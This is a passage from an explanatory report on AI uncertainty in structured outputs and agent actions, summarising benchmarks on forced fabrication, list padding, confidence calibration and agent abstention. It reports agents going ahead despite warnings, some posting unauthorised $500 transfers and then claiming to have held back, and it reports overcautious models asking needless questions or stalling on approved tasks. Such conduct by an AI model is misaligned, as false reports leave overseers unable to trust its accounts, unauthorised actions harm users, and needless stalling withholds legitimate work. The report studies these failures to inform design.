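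Enforcing a schema doesn't make the values correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. Exact matching is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American". Still, a program that checks only the format would accept nearly all of these records.

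### One question in three formats

A system writing free text can hedge within a sentence, as in "probably a burst pipe, but the plumber's report is missing". When it must choose from a closed list, it can express doubt only if the list includes an *escape value*, an entry such as "insufficient evidence" that shows the system could not fill the field.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how the answer format affects fabrication by asking 13 models questions that had no answer. In the main test, a model saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in prose, in a form with escape values, or in a form without them. The form without escape values required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. Any concrete claim about the replies counted as a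 fabrication.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in all 40 trials) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
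| Six other open-weight models | 82–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the form most clearly. In prose, it almost always pointed out that it had no replies to judge from, and when the form included an escape value, it always used it. Without an escape value, it reported a "mixed" reaction and listed themes from replies it had never seen. Its only options were to invent an entry or break the format, so whoever designed the form shares the blame for the 100% fabrication rate.

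The form made less difference for most of the other models. Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. Escape values rarely helped them. Gemma 4 26B was the only open-weight model that avoided fabrication in more than a tenth of trials when the form included escape values.

When the form had no escape values, Haiku and Opus mostly refused to fill it in and wrote an explanation instead. The explanation is honest, but a program that expects JSON can't read it and will treat it as a crash. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination of model and form that avoided both fabrication and format errors.

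Usman then used constrained decoding on five open-weight models, which made refusing in prose impossible. The models fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. In about 200 trials with the escape value available, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but did 12 times for how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape value where using it would mean giving no answer. The counts show that these models can produce the value, but don't explain why they used it only for how controversial the post was.

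A second test used 20 customer support tickets about phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In the form without escape values, GPT-5.5 picked a customer sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials and invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quote, because the quote field accepted free text and it could write "no quote available".

Some of the invented sentiments were reasonable guesses. GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated", which may well be true of a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. But this entry looks the same as one based on the call itself.

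None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets, although Sonnet had invented crowd reactions in 90% of trials. A model's behaviour on one kind of form therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. When the transcript was available, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not refusing out of general caution.

Telling models in the prompt not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. But in the form without escape values, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested.

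The samples are small, with 40 trials in most cells of the table, 20 in the ticket test and 10 per model for the instruction. Forty fabrications in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 91%, and no fabrications in 20 trials are compatible with a rate as high as 16%. Usman accessed the closed models through command-line tools that may add hidden instructions. The paper appeared in July 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same test on newer closed models.

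### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also force output by setting how many entries a list must have. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested this on eight open-weight models with 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, the next sentence of the email, and "Thanks, Alan".

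For documents with fewer true items than the minimum of three or five, the table shows how often the list had more entries than there were true items.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line allowing fewer | about 31% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

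Even without a minimum, about a third of the lists were too long, which is ordinary extraction error. The 90.1% is an almost automatic result of enforcement, since the models could hardly stop early. The "N/A" result is more informative, because the models had an honest way to complete the list and still padded half the time. The two smallest models padded more than 80% of their lists.

Allowing "N/A" worked much better when the schema required only one entry and the document contained none. Enforcing that minimum led to at least one false entry in 82.4% of lists. With "N/A" allowed, the share fell to 30.0%, slightly lower than with no minimum. A one-entry minimum is also more common. Of about 9,500 real schemas that Barali and Paudel examined, 7.7% required at least one entry in some list, but only 0.3% required two or more.

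An instruction to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum removed the effect on average, but the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema set no minimum.

Padding is hard to detect because most of it comes from the document. When a minimum was displayed, nearly half of the extra entries passed a check that their text occurred in the source. Padding increases when software rejects short lists. When Barali and Paudel sent short lists back with the usual error message, Qwen3.5-9B's share of lists with too many entries went up from 10.0% to 69.0%, and Kimi K3's went up from 14.0% to 78.3%.

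Having the model reason in writing first didn't help either. When the form displayed a minimum, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of over-long lists from about 45% to over 80%. The model mentioned the shortage in its reasoning in almost nine out of ten of the padded cases, but the completed form didn't show that doubt.

Barali and Paudel also tested six larger or newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, and all six lengthened their lists when given a minimum. They tested no closed models. GPT-5.5 might pad its lists less, since it invented complaints in only 3 of Usman's 20 tickets.

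### Making room for doubt

A form's designer can add room for doubt in several ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Remedy | Example | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Escape value | "insufficient evidence" | The model ignores it, or uses it for something it overlooked |
| Companion confidence field | "confidence: 55" | Nearly every entry gets a high number |
| Status field | "inferred" | The model labels a guess "observed" |
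| Pointer to the evidence | "photograph 2" | The passage exists but doesn't support the entry |
| Ranked alternatives | "burst pipe, flood, roof leak" | A later program keeps only the first |
| Machine-readable refusal | "status: insufficient_data", with a reason | The field stays empty, and a program without a plan for refusals stops |

#### Escape values

An empty field is ambiguous. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which describes a dataset that a language model extracted from engineering articles, notes that a missing value can mean that the article didn't report it or that the model failed to find it. A form should therefore have separate codes, such as "not in the documents" and "documents unreadable". Someone who sees the first code can ask the customer for more documents, and someone who sees the second can ask for a better scan.

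Scoring also affects whether developers choose models that use an escape option such as null. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of document extraction, counts null as correct for a blank field and an invented value as an error. This is fairer than plain accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. But if the document does contain a value, null scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing at an invoice number that is visible but smudged.

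#### Confidence fields

A confidence field is easy to add to a form, but models often fill it with numbers near the top of the scale, as earlier sections showed. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) found the same pattern when two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted attackers, software flaws and attack techniques from security reports. More than 97% of their confidence figures were between 80 and 100, but only 5% to 32% of their entries were correct, depending on the type of entry. OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1-Sol was no better calibrated.

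The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. The reference answers list only the main items for each attack, and Qian estimates that about a fifth of the false entries were relevant items outside that list. But about two thirds were background mentions, such as a flaw from an earlier attack, which are real mistakes.

Ranking entries by how often they reappeared in five repeated runs worked better. For attackers named by DeepSeek, half of the top 30% were correct, compared with 32% overall. This ranking can help decide what a reviewer should read first, but it isn't accurate enough to let entries through unchecked. In 45 tests, Qian added one sentence with a false attribution to a report, which overturned at least 95.6% of the high-confidence judgements.

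Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had more success estimating confidence outside the form. On invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.692 for stated confidence, 0.744 for agreement among five samples, and 0.928 for Kumar's program. The program compared two readings of each invoice, one to find a value for every field and one to list whatever stood out on the page, and also used signals such as the legibility of the text. A value found only in the first reading suggested that the model had made it up to fill the field. The program had the advantage of training on about 1,100 labelled fields, and legibility alone, with similar training, reached 0.896. For scanned forms, poor legibility may therefore be a better warning of errors than the model's stated confidence.

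The position of the confidence field matters too. OpenAI's models write fields in schema order, so if the confidence field comes before the entry, the model writes a confidence number for an entry it hasn't written yet. Anthropic's models write required fields first, then optional ones.

#### Status and evidence

A status field records how a value was chosen. Four labels cover most cases: "observed" for something a document states, "inferred" for a conclusion, "default" for a standard value entered when there is no information, and "precaution" for a value chosen to limit harm. GPT-5.5's "frustrated" would have been a fair entry if it had been labeled "inferred".

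It is unclear how accurately models fill in such a status field, and a model that invents a value can also invent its status. Ordinary software can set some of the labels more safely. A program that inserts the default or chooses the precaution can record that it did so. It can also reject the label "observed" unless the evidence field names a passage that exists.

Evidence pointers are unreliable, though. Under Qian's strictest check, only 24% to 40% of them led to text that contained the claimed evidence. Some failed because the models gave a technique's standard name where the report described it in ordinary language. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes an overly strict verification step that deleted correct values because their support was spread over several parts of the document. A failed check should therefore change "observed" to "inferred"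 and leave the value in place.

Anthropic has a citation feature that links an answer to passages in a document, but it doesn't work with JSON output. When the output is JSON, the model has to write its pointer to the passage into an ordinary field, and the developer has to check it.

#### Alternatives and refusals

Ranked alternatives keep information that a single value leaves out, such as a flood being a serious possibility. But asking for "the three most likely causes" requires at least three entries, which encourages padding. For a short closed list, a separate probability field for each cause is safer. Software should check that the probabilities add up to 1, because a schema can't guarantee this.

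In the ticket test, Opus refused with a small JSON record of its own design, which gave the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program can read such a record and pass the case to a person, which it can't do with a prose refusal. But the form didn't allow for this record, so an ordinary program would still have rejected it. The refusal channels that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are for requests that a model declines on safety grounds, so developers have to define their own for missing evidence.

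### Imputed values in official statistics

Statistical agencies faced this problem long before language models. When a household leaves an income question blank, the agency often fills in a plausible value, because dropping every incomplete household would distort the results. This is called *imputation*. The US Census Bureau publishes *allocation flags* with its American Community Survey data to mark which answers it filled in. Researchers can keep those values, exclude them or check whether they change a result.

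A flag shows that an answer is uncertain but not how uncertain. In the 1970s, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed *multiple imputation* to measure that uncertainty. The agency fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values, producing several complete copies of the data. An analyst runs the same calculation on every copy and averages the results. If the results differ widely, the missing answers add a lot of uncertainty. The Federal Reserve, for example, publishes its Survey of Consumer Finances data in five such copies.

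Suppose the insurer has 100 claims like the one in the example, each with a 35% chance of a flood. Entering the most probable cause every time gives no floods, and entering the precaution every time gives 100. If the software instead draws a cause at random for each claim and repeats this five times, it might count 28, 34, 35, 37 and 41 floods. The average is 35, and the variance between the copies is 22.5. Rubin's rule for *m* copies is

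total variance = average variance within copies + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between copies.

The insurer is counting floods in these particular claims, so there is no sampling error within a copy and the first term is zero. The total is 1.2 × 22.5 = 27, which gives a standard error of about 5. The insurer can report about 35 floods, give or take 5. It could also have added up the 35% probabilities directly. The copies are useful when the next program accepts only one cause per claim, because that program can run once on each of the five copies.

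The draws are only as accurate as the probabilities behind them. They suit totals rather than single cases, so a random draw should not determine whether a customer's claim is handled as a roof leak.

### The record before and after

The original insurance record had one field for the cause, and the software entered "flood" as a precaution. A redesigned record separates the belief from the handling:

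| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of damage | Flood | *(removed)* |
| Most likely cause | | Burst pipe |
| Probabilities | | Burst pipe 0.55, flood 0.35, roof leak 0.10 |
| Status of the cause | | Inferred |
| Evidence | | Photographs 1–3 |
| Missing | | Plumber's report |
| Handle as | | Flood |
| Status of the handling | | Precaution |

The language model needs only to give the probabilities and the evidence and to name the missing document. Ordinary software can pick the most likely cause, work out the handling from the expected losses and set both status fields. The fields then can't contradict each other, and the losses stay out of the model's input, where they could distort its probabilities.

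The new record takes more storage and more of a clerk's attention. A company can reduce the attention needed by showing only the handling and the missing document at first, and the rest on request.

### When a later program copies only the value

Even when a form records confidence, a later program may ignore it. Suppose a program that checks insurance cover reads "handle as: flood" but ignores the status field. If the customer's policy excludes floods, the program rejects a claim that is most likely for a burst pipe. The software that filled in the form chose "flood" to avoid missing contaminated walls, and its expected losses didn't include the harm of wrongly refusing a customer.

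When a system consists of several programs, they pass along tool calls, search queries and filled-in fields. Each of these entries records what the previous program decided but not how close the decision was, so a near tie and a certainty can produce the same entry. The next program then tends to treat the entry as reliable because it has the right format. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence laundering* in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.

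As a result, the last program can report a confidence that is far too high. Suppose a program schedules repairs and picks the right one 90% of the time when the cause on file is correct, but never when the cause is wrong. If the cause on file is "burst pipe" and has a 55% chance of being correct, the program's choice has a 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5% chance of being right. But if the program received only the words "burst pipe", without the 55%, it will report 90%.

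Shi and colleagues found that passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving model less overconfident for every model they tested. They argue that a single number isn't enough, because it doesn't show why a decision is doubtful or what to do about it. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal activity, which may contain traces of alternatives that it never wrote down. This requires access to both models' internals, and no clerk or auditor could read the result. For a claims record, probabilities and the name of the missing document already show the next program what is doubtful and how to settle it.

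*LProp* (2026) points out that detailed descriptions of uncertainty make the input longer at every step, while compact ones lose information. A warning can also stay in the text but lose its effect. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewing program notes that a message lacks approval. The summary for the next program still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, so that program sends the message.

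A safer record states the consequence as well as the doubt, for example "do not use for cover decisions before the plumber's report arrives". The designer can also build the status into the value itself, with codes such as "flood_confirmed" and "flood_precaution". A program that copies only the value then also copies the status, and a program written to handle only the code "flood" stops with an error instead of rejecting the claim. However, the insurer has to update every program that reads the field.

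### Whether an escape value is just abstention

An escape value, such as "unknown", lets the system abstain on a single field. Adding one to a form removes the problem of forced outputs, at least where only the form required an answer. This is often the right solution, as with a field for the customer's mood, where there is no reason to exclude "unknown".

An escape value helps less where the task itself requires a decision, as in triage. The system still has to send the claim somewhere, so the escape is one more possible output with its own loss. Suppose it sends the claim to an expert who always finds the true cause. If the expert costs 150 per claim, the escape is better than entering "flood", which has an expected loss of 270. If the expert costs 400, the system should enter "flood" even though it can abstain.

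An institution may also forbid escape values, perhaps because an old database accepts only three codes. Often a comment field, or a second table linked by claim number, can still hold the probabilities and the status. Otherwise, the institution can at least set a rule for doubtful cases, such as "enter the cause with the lowest expected loss", and publish it so that readers of the database know that "flood" may have been entered as a precaution.

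A note on the whole database can also express uncertainty. In the earlier example of a compulsory field, the system would have left 300 of 1,000 entries blank if allowed, and only 40% of the answers it gave instead were right. The insurer can publish both figures next to the data. An actuary who uses the database will then know that about 180 of the 300 entries are probably false, though not which ones. If the insurer has also recorded the true causes for a sample of the 300, the actuary can correct the totals.

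## Actions chosen under doubt

When the cause of some damage is uncertain, software can write "probably a burst pipe", but nobody can qualify an action in this way. If an agent deletes a file that is probably unwanted, the file is gone just as it would be if the agent had been certain. The agent can therefore express doubt only through which action it chooses and what it reports about that action. The choice matters more, because a report can't restore the file.

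A *hedged action* works acceptably well whichever possibility turns out to be true, such as moving a file to an archive instead of deleting it. Agents don't always look for one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent that proceeds despite uncertainty usually does so silently, without recording its assumption or giving a person a chance to step in.

### Tidying a folder

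Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of old files and then goes offline. The agent believes with probability *p* that the files are unwanted. It can delete them, archive them or leave them alone. The table gives each result's value to the user, so higher numbers are better, unlike the losses used earlier.

| Action | If unwanted | If wanted | Average value | Average at *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
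| Delete | +10 | −200 | 210*p* − 200 | −53 |
| Archive | +8 | −5 | 13*p* − 5 | +4.1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Archiving unwanted files is slightly worse than deleting them because they still take up space. If wanted files are archived, the user has to take the time to find and restore them.

Archiving beats leaving the files when 13*p* − 5 is above zero, which means *p* > 5/13, or about 0.385. Deleting beats archiving when 210*p* − 200 > 13*p* − 5, which means *p* > 195/197, or about 0.990. The agent should archive when *p* is between those limits.

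In hindsight, archiving is never the best action. If the files were unwanted, deleting them would have been 2 points better, and if they were wanted, leaving them would have been 5 points better. Archiving has the highest average score because the agent doesn't know whether the files are wanted. An agent that settled on the more likely possibility, that they are unwanted, and acted on it would delete them and lose 53 points on average.

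Being able to archive the files also raises the confidence needed to delete them. If the agent could only delete the files or leave them, it should delete them when it is more than 95.2% sure. An agent that is 97% sure should archive the files if it can and delete them otherwise.

These limits depend on the loss from restoring archived files. If that loss is *u* instead of 5, archiving is best between *u*/(8 + *u*) and (200 − *u*)/(202 − *u*).

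| Situation | Archive if *p* is between |
|---|---|
| Restoring costs 1 | 11.1% and 99.0% |
| Restoring costs 5 | 38.5% and 99.0% |
| Restoring costs 50 | 86.2% and 98.7% |
| Restoring costs 160 or more | Never |
| Restoring costs 5, and a backup cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to 20 | 38.5% and 88.2% |

When folders are harder to restore, it is mostly the lower limit that rises, so the agent should leave more of them alone. A backup lowers the upper limit, so the agent can delete files at a level of confidence that would be too low without one.

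Archiving also gives the user time to object. Suppose a user who wanted the files would have an 80% chance of noticing within a month that they were missing. If a month passes without a complaint, the probability that the files are unwanted rises from 70% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%. This is still well below 99%, so the agent shouldn't empty the archive after a month of silence. It could empty it then only if the user were about 98% likely to notice missing files within the month.

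### Other ways to hedge

An agent can limit the damage from a mistake by doing part of the task first. If it has to email a new price to 5,000 customers, it can send 50 emails and wait for replies, so that a wrong price reaches only 50 people. This works when people notice mistakes quickly, as they would with a wrong price. A wrong tax code might go unnoticed until the next year, long after the agent had applied it to everyone.

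The agent can also prepare everything except the last step and leave a draft for approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend this for binding commitments. The agent should name the exact action and its main details so that the user knows what they are approving, for example by asking "Send this price list to 5,000 customers at 9 a.m.?" instead of "Are you sure?"

Sometimes a system only needs to gather information before acting. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user telling a travel agent program to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some current models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed. The user then had no flight. Checking for a seat before cancelling would have prevented this.

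An agent may not need to resolve the doubt at all. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give the example of a group choosing an apartment when one of their preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whichever way that preference goes, the agent can choose it without asking. Their rule has three parts:

- If at least one action is acceptable under every reading of the request, take it.
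- If each reading allows some action but no action suits all of them, ask the question that would decide between them.
- If no action meets the requirements, propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

The third case is easy to confuse with the second. If no apartment fits both the budget and the commute, learning more about the group's tastes won't help, so the agent should suggest a higher budget or a longer commute.

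#### Handing the choice to a stronger model

An agent can also pass a doubtful step to a more capable model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A small model proposed each action, and if its token probabilities showed uncertainty above a threshold, a large model chose the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for about five calls to the large model per run.

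| Who chooses the actions | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9 |
| Small model, with random steps passed on | 76.0% | $14 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps passed on | 79.0% | $15 |
| Large model (Qwen3-480B) | 79.3% | $52 |

Sending the uncertain steps, about 15% of the total, to the large model matched the large model's performance at less than a third of the cost. But sending random steps achieved most of the 11-point gain, so only about 3 points came from knowing which steps were uncertain. With 400 tasks, that 3-point difference is not much larger than chance variation.

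The uncertainty signal was also fairly weak. When the researchers checked it against another model's judgement of which steps were sensible, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the chosen action and 0.60 to 0.68 for the written reasoning before the action.

A stronger model helps when the small one lacks skill or knowledge, but not when only the user has the missing information. No model can work out from the word "tidy" alone whether this user wants to keep old tax returns.

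### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI has published rules for such cases in its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version includes a case almost identical to the folder example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under the Model Spec, an assistant that receives an unclear request should give an answer that works despite the ambiguity or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. When it acts for a user, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

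Under the same version, the assistant and the user should agree on a *scope of autonomy* before a long task. This covers which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. For a business trip to London, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm them all at once. It can then make the bookings without asking about each one.

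Within that scope, OpenAI prefers actions that are easy to reverse, especially ones the assistant can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup or doing a trial run, and it should document what it did and how to reverse it. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. If doubt remains, the assistant's assumptions should be acceptable across the plausible scenarios, which is close to the definition of a hedged action.

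OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision changed the section on controlling and communicating side effects from a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, to a user-level default, which a user can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

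The revised Spec also tells models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz summarises the advice for ambiguous requests as covering every reading if possible, and otherwise asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and act, gives similar guidance in less detail. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as posing a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing is usually most worth the delay just before one.

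Both companies want agents to keep working despite small doubts and to stop before actions they can't undo. But these documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI noted in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully match it.

### How doubt adds up

Most tasks take more than one step. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

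0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An agent that writes "95% sure" beside every step can be accurate each time and still badly mislead the user about the whole task. To be 95% sure of getting all the steps right in a ten-step task, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each one. It should report its confidence in the final result as well as in the steps.

The steps of a task are often not independent, so knowing that each of ten steps is right 95% of the time only places the chance that the whole task succeeds between 50% and 95%. The chance is 95% if one misread instruction is the only thing that can go wrong, because all ten steps then succeed or fail together. It is 50% if no run ever contains more than one mistake, because the ten 5% risks then add up.

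Mistakes also tend to cluster, because an early one puts the agent in a situation where later steps are harder. In the ALFWorld runs, most of the calls to the large model came late. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain the further it follows a wrong path. When mistakes cluster, an average accuracy of 95% per step comes from many runs with no mistakes and a few with a lot of them. More than 60% of runs then succeed, but the failures are worse. An agent that waits for high uncertainty before asking for help may also ask only after its mistakes have caused damage.

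The agent can correct some of its mistakes. If each step is right 95% of the time, and the agent checks after each step and can catch and undo half of its mistakes, each step is effectively right 97.5% of the time and all ten steps succeed about 78% of the time. This is another reason to prefer reversible steps, since checking can't restore a deleted file.

### When agents should have stopped

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents notice when they shouldn't act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools for things like email, files and payments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail. In the first, the agent had everything it needed. In the second, a problem such as missing information, a broken tool or conflicting records made the action unjustified, and the agent should have refused or asked. An agent passed a pair only if it got both tasks right, so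 one that always acted or always refused would score zero. An agent that chose at random whether to act could score at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks that called for acting but only 59.1% of those that called for holding back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back.

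Agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. This is a problem because, as the folder example shows, the right level of caution depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

When agents failed, they had often seen a warning but not acted on it. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Agents did worst on conflicting evidence, passing only 28% of pairs. In one such task, a document's own data gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave 2025.

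The failures also differed in how much they left the user knowing:

| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped and explained, or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but didn't say that anything was wrong | 17.8% |
| Went ahead as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group has only 115 runs, but it is the most dangerous because the user has no reason to check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved like this in about one in ten of the tasks that involved changes. In some runs, they posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable.

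The test is limited because each model attempted each task once, software generated the tasks, and another model judged the replies. Three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated at least 94 of them well designed. The study counts only a refusal or a question as a success when the agent should stop, so it provides little evidence about how well agents choose between hedged actions. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5, are also no longer the strongest.

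### Needless questions

Li and colleagues found the opposite fault in newer models. They wrote 4,320 puzzles about dividing objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. In half of them, the model had enough information to act. In the others, it needed to ask a question or propose a change to the requirements. They used exact calculation to determine the right response to each puzzle.

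GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on puzzles where it should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Astra intervened needlessly in 14% of these puzzles and Sonnet in 22%. On puzzles that did call for a question or a change, Astra's error rate was below 1% and Sonnet's was about 4%.

The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues put all the facts in one message and presented asking as a possible response. The agents in the other study had to find the warning themselves in the middle of a task, with tools that let them carry on. A model that readily asks when the question is about doubt may still be slow to stop while working on something else.

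Asking the model for evidence reduced needless interventions. When the prompt described the required answer precisely and asked the model to write out evidence, such as which action would suit each reading, Astra's success rate on matched pairs rose from 85.7% to 95.2%, and Sonnet's from 74.1% to 88.7%. A developer could ask an agent to write out the same kind of evidence before it interrupts anyone.

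#### What a question costs

In the folder example, if the user is online and always answers correctly, an agent that asks first will delete unwanted files and leave wanted ones. This has an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. Archiving without asking is worth 4.1 points, so asking is better only if the penalty is less than 2.9 points.

That assumes the user reads the question. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that too many requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything automatically. If a user approves a deletion without reading, its average value is −53. If this happens with a probability of *h*, asking for permission to delete is worth

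(1 − *h*) × 7 + *h* × (−53) = 7 − 60*h*,

even if the interruption costs nothing. Once *h* exceeds about 5%, archiving without asking is better. A confirmation request can therefore be the riskier choice, because it lets the agent do something it would never have done on its own judgement.

#### Instructions and checkpoints

Telling an agent to be careful can make it useless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer infrastructure. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a required detail, couldn't verify something it relied on, or had no clear permission. In the other 24, it had everything it needed, including explicit approval. They compared agents with no policy on pausing, agents with a written policy in the prompt, and agents with a *checkpoint*, a separate program that examined each action before it ran.

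| Model | Hazardous cases stopped: no policy / prompt / checkpoint | Approved tasks completed: no policy / prompt / checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 78% / 90% | 71% / 79% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

With the written policy, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks. It kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures with the same policy, so a developer can't predict the policy's effect without testing it.

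The checkpoint did best because it checked each call for specific requirements instead of relying on the agent's overall uncertainty. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason. If any of these is missing, the checkpoint stops the call, however confident the agent is, and the agent asks the user for the missing item. A second model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has approved this particular action.

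These results are preliminary. There were only 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the figure by about 4 points, and the models are older. A company with hundreds of tools would also have to decide what each tool requires.

Common tests of agents give developers little reason to do this work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an earlier finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They add that an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Right-or-wrong grading of answers creates the same incentive to guess.

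### The report after acting

Once the agent has acted, its report is the only place left to put the doubt into words. For the folder, a good report could contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Moved 214 files from "Old projects" to "Archive, 5 December". Deleted nothing. |
| What it assumed | You no longer need these files, because nobody has opened them since 2023. |
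| How sure it was | About 70%. |
| What would show it was wrong | A colleague or a program still uses a file in this folder. |
| How to undo it | Move the archive folder back. The files stay there until you delete them. |

The 70% refers to whether the user wants the files. The agent may be certain that the move worked, and a report of only "completed successfully" would convey that certainty and omit the doubt. The assumption belongs next to the number for the same reason a form should mark an entry as inferred. A user who knows the folder holds tax records can then see that "nobody has opened them" is a poor reason to think nobody needs them.

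The line about what would reveal the mistake gives the user something to check, unlike "Let me know if anything is wrong," which doesn't help a user who may not know where to look. In a team, the best person to check may be someone who never saw the original request.

Ordinary software should write the first part of the report from the action log, because a model's own account isn't reliable enough. In 115 runs, agents acted and then claimed they hadn't. The model can add the assumption it made and its confidence, preferably recorded before it acts, so that a good result doesn't make the guess look safer than it was.

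An agent that stops should report too. In the runs where agents quietly took no harmful action, the user could easily have believed the task was done. Without a record, nobody can tell a sensible pause from a crash. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each pause to leave a record of the time, the blocked tool, the missing condition, the user's message, what the agent did next and how that turned out.

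A short report is enough for small tasks, and users would not read twenty long ones a day, just as they would not read twenty confirmation requests. The agent can state its assumption and how to undo the action in the first two lines and keep the rest in the log. If undoing has a deadline, such as when a bin empties after 30 days, the agent should include the date in those lines too.

Some actions, such as a bank transfer to a stranger, probably can't be undone. Before taking one, the agent should say so, give the other details it would normally report afterward, and ask for approval.

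## Confidence displays in decision support

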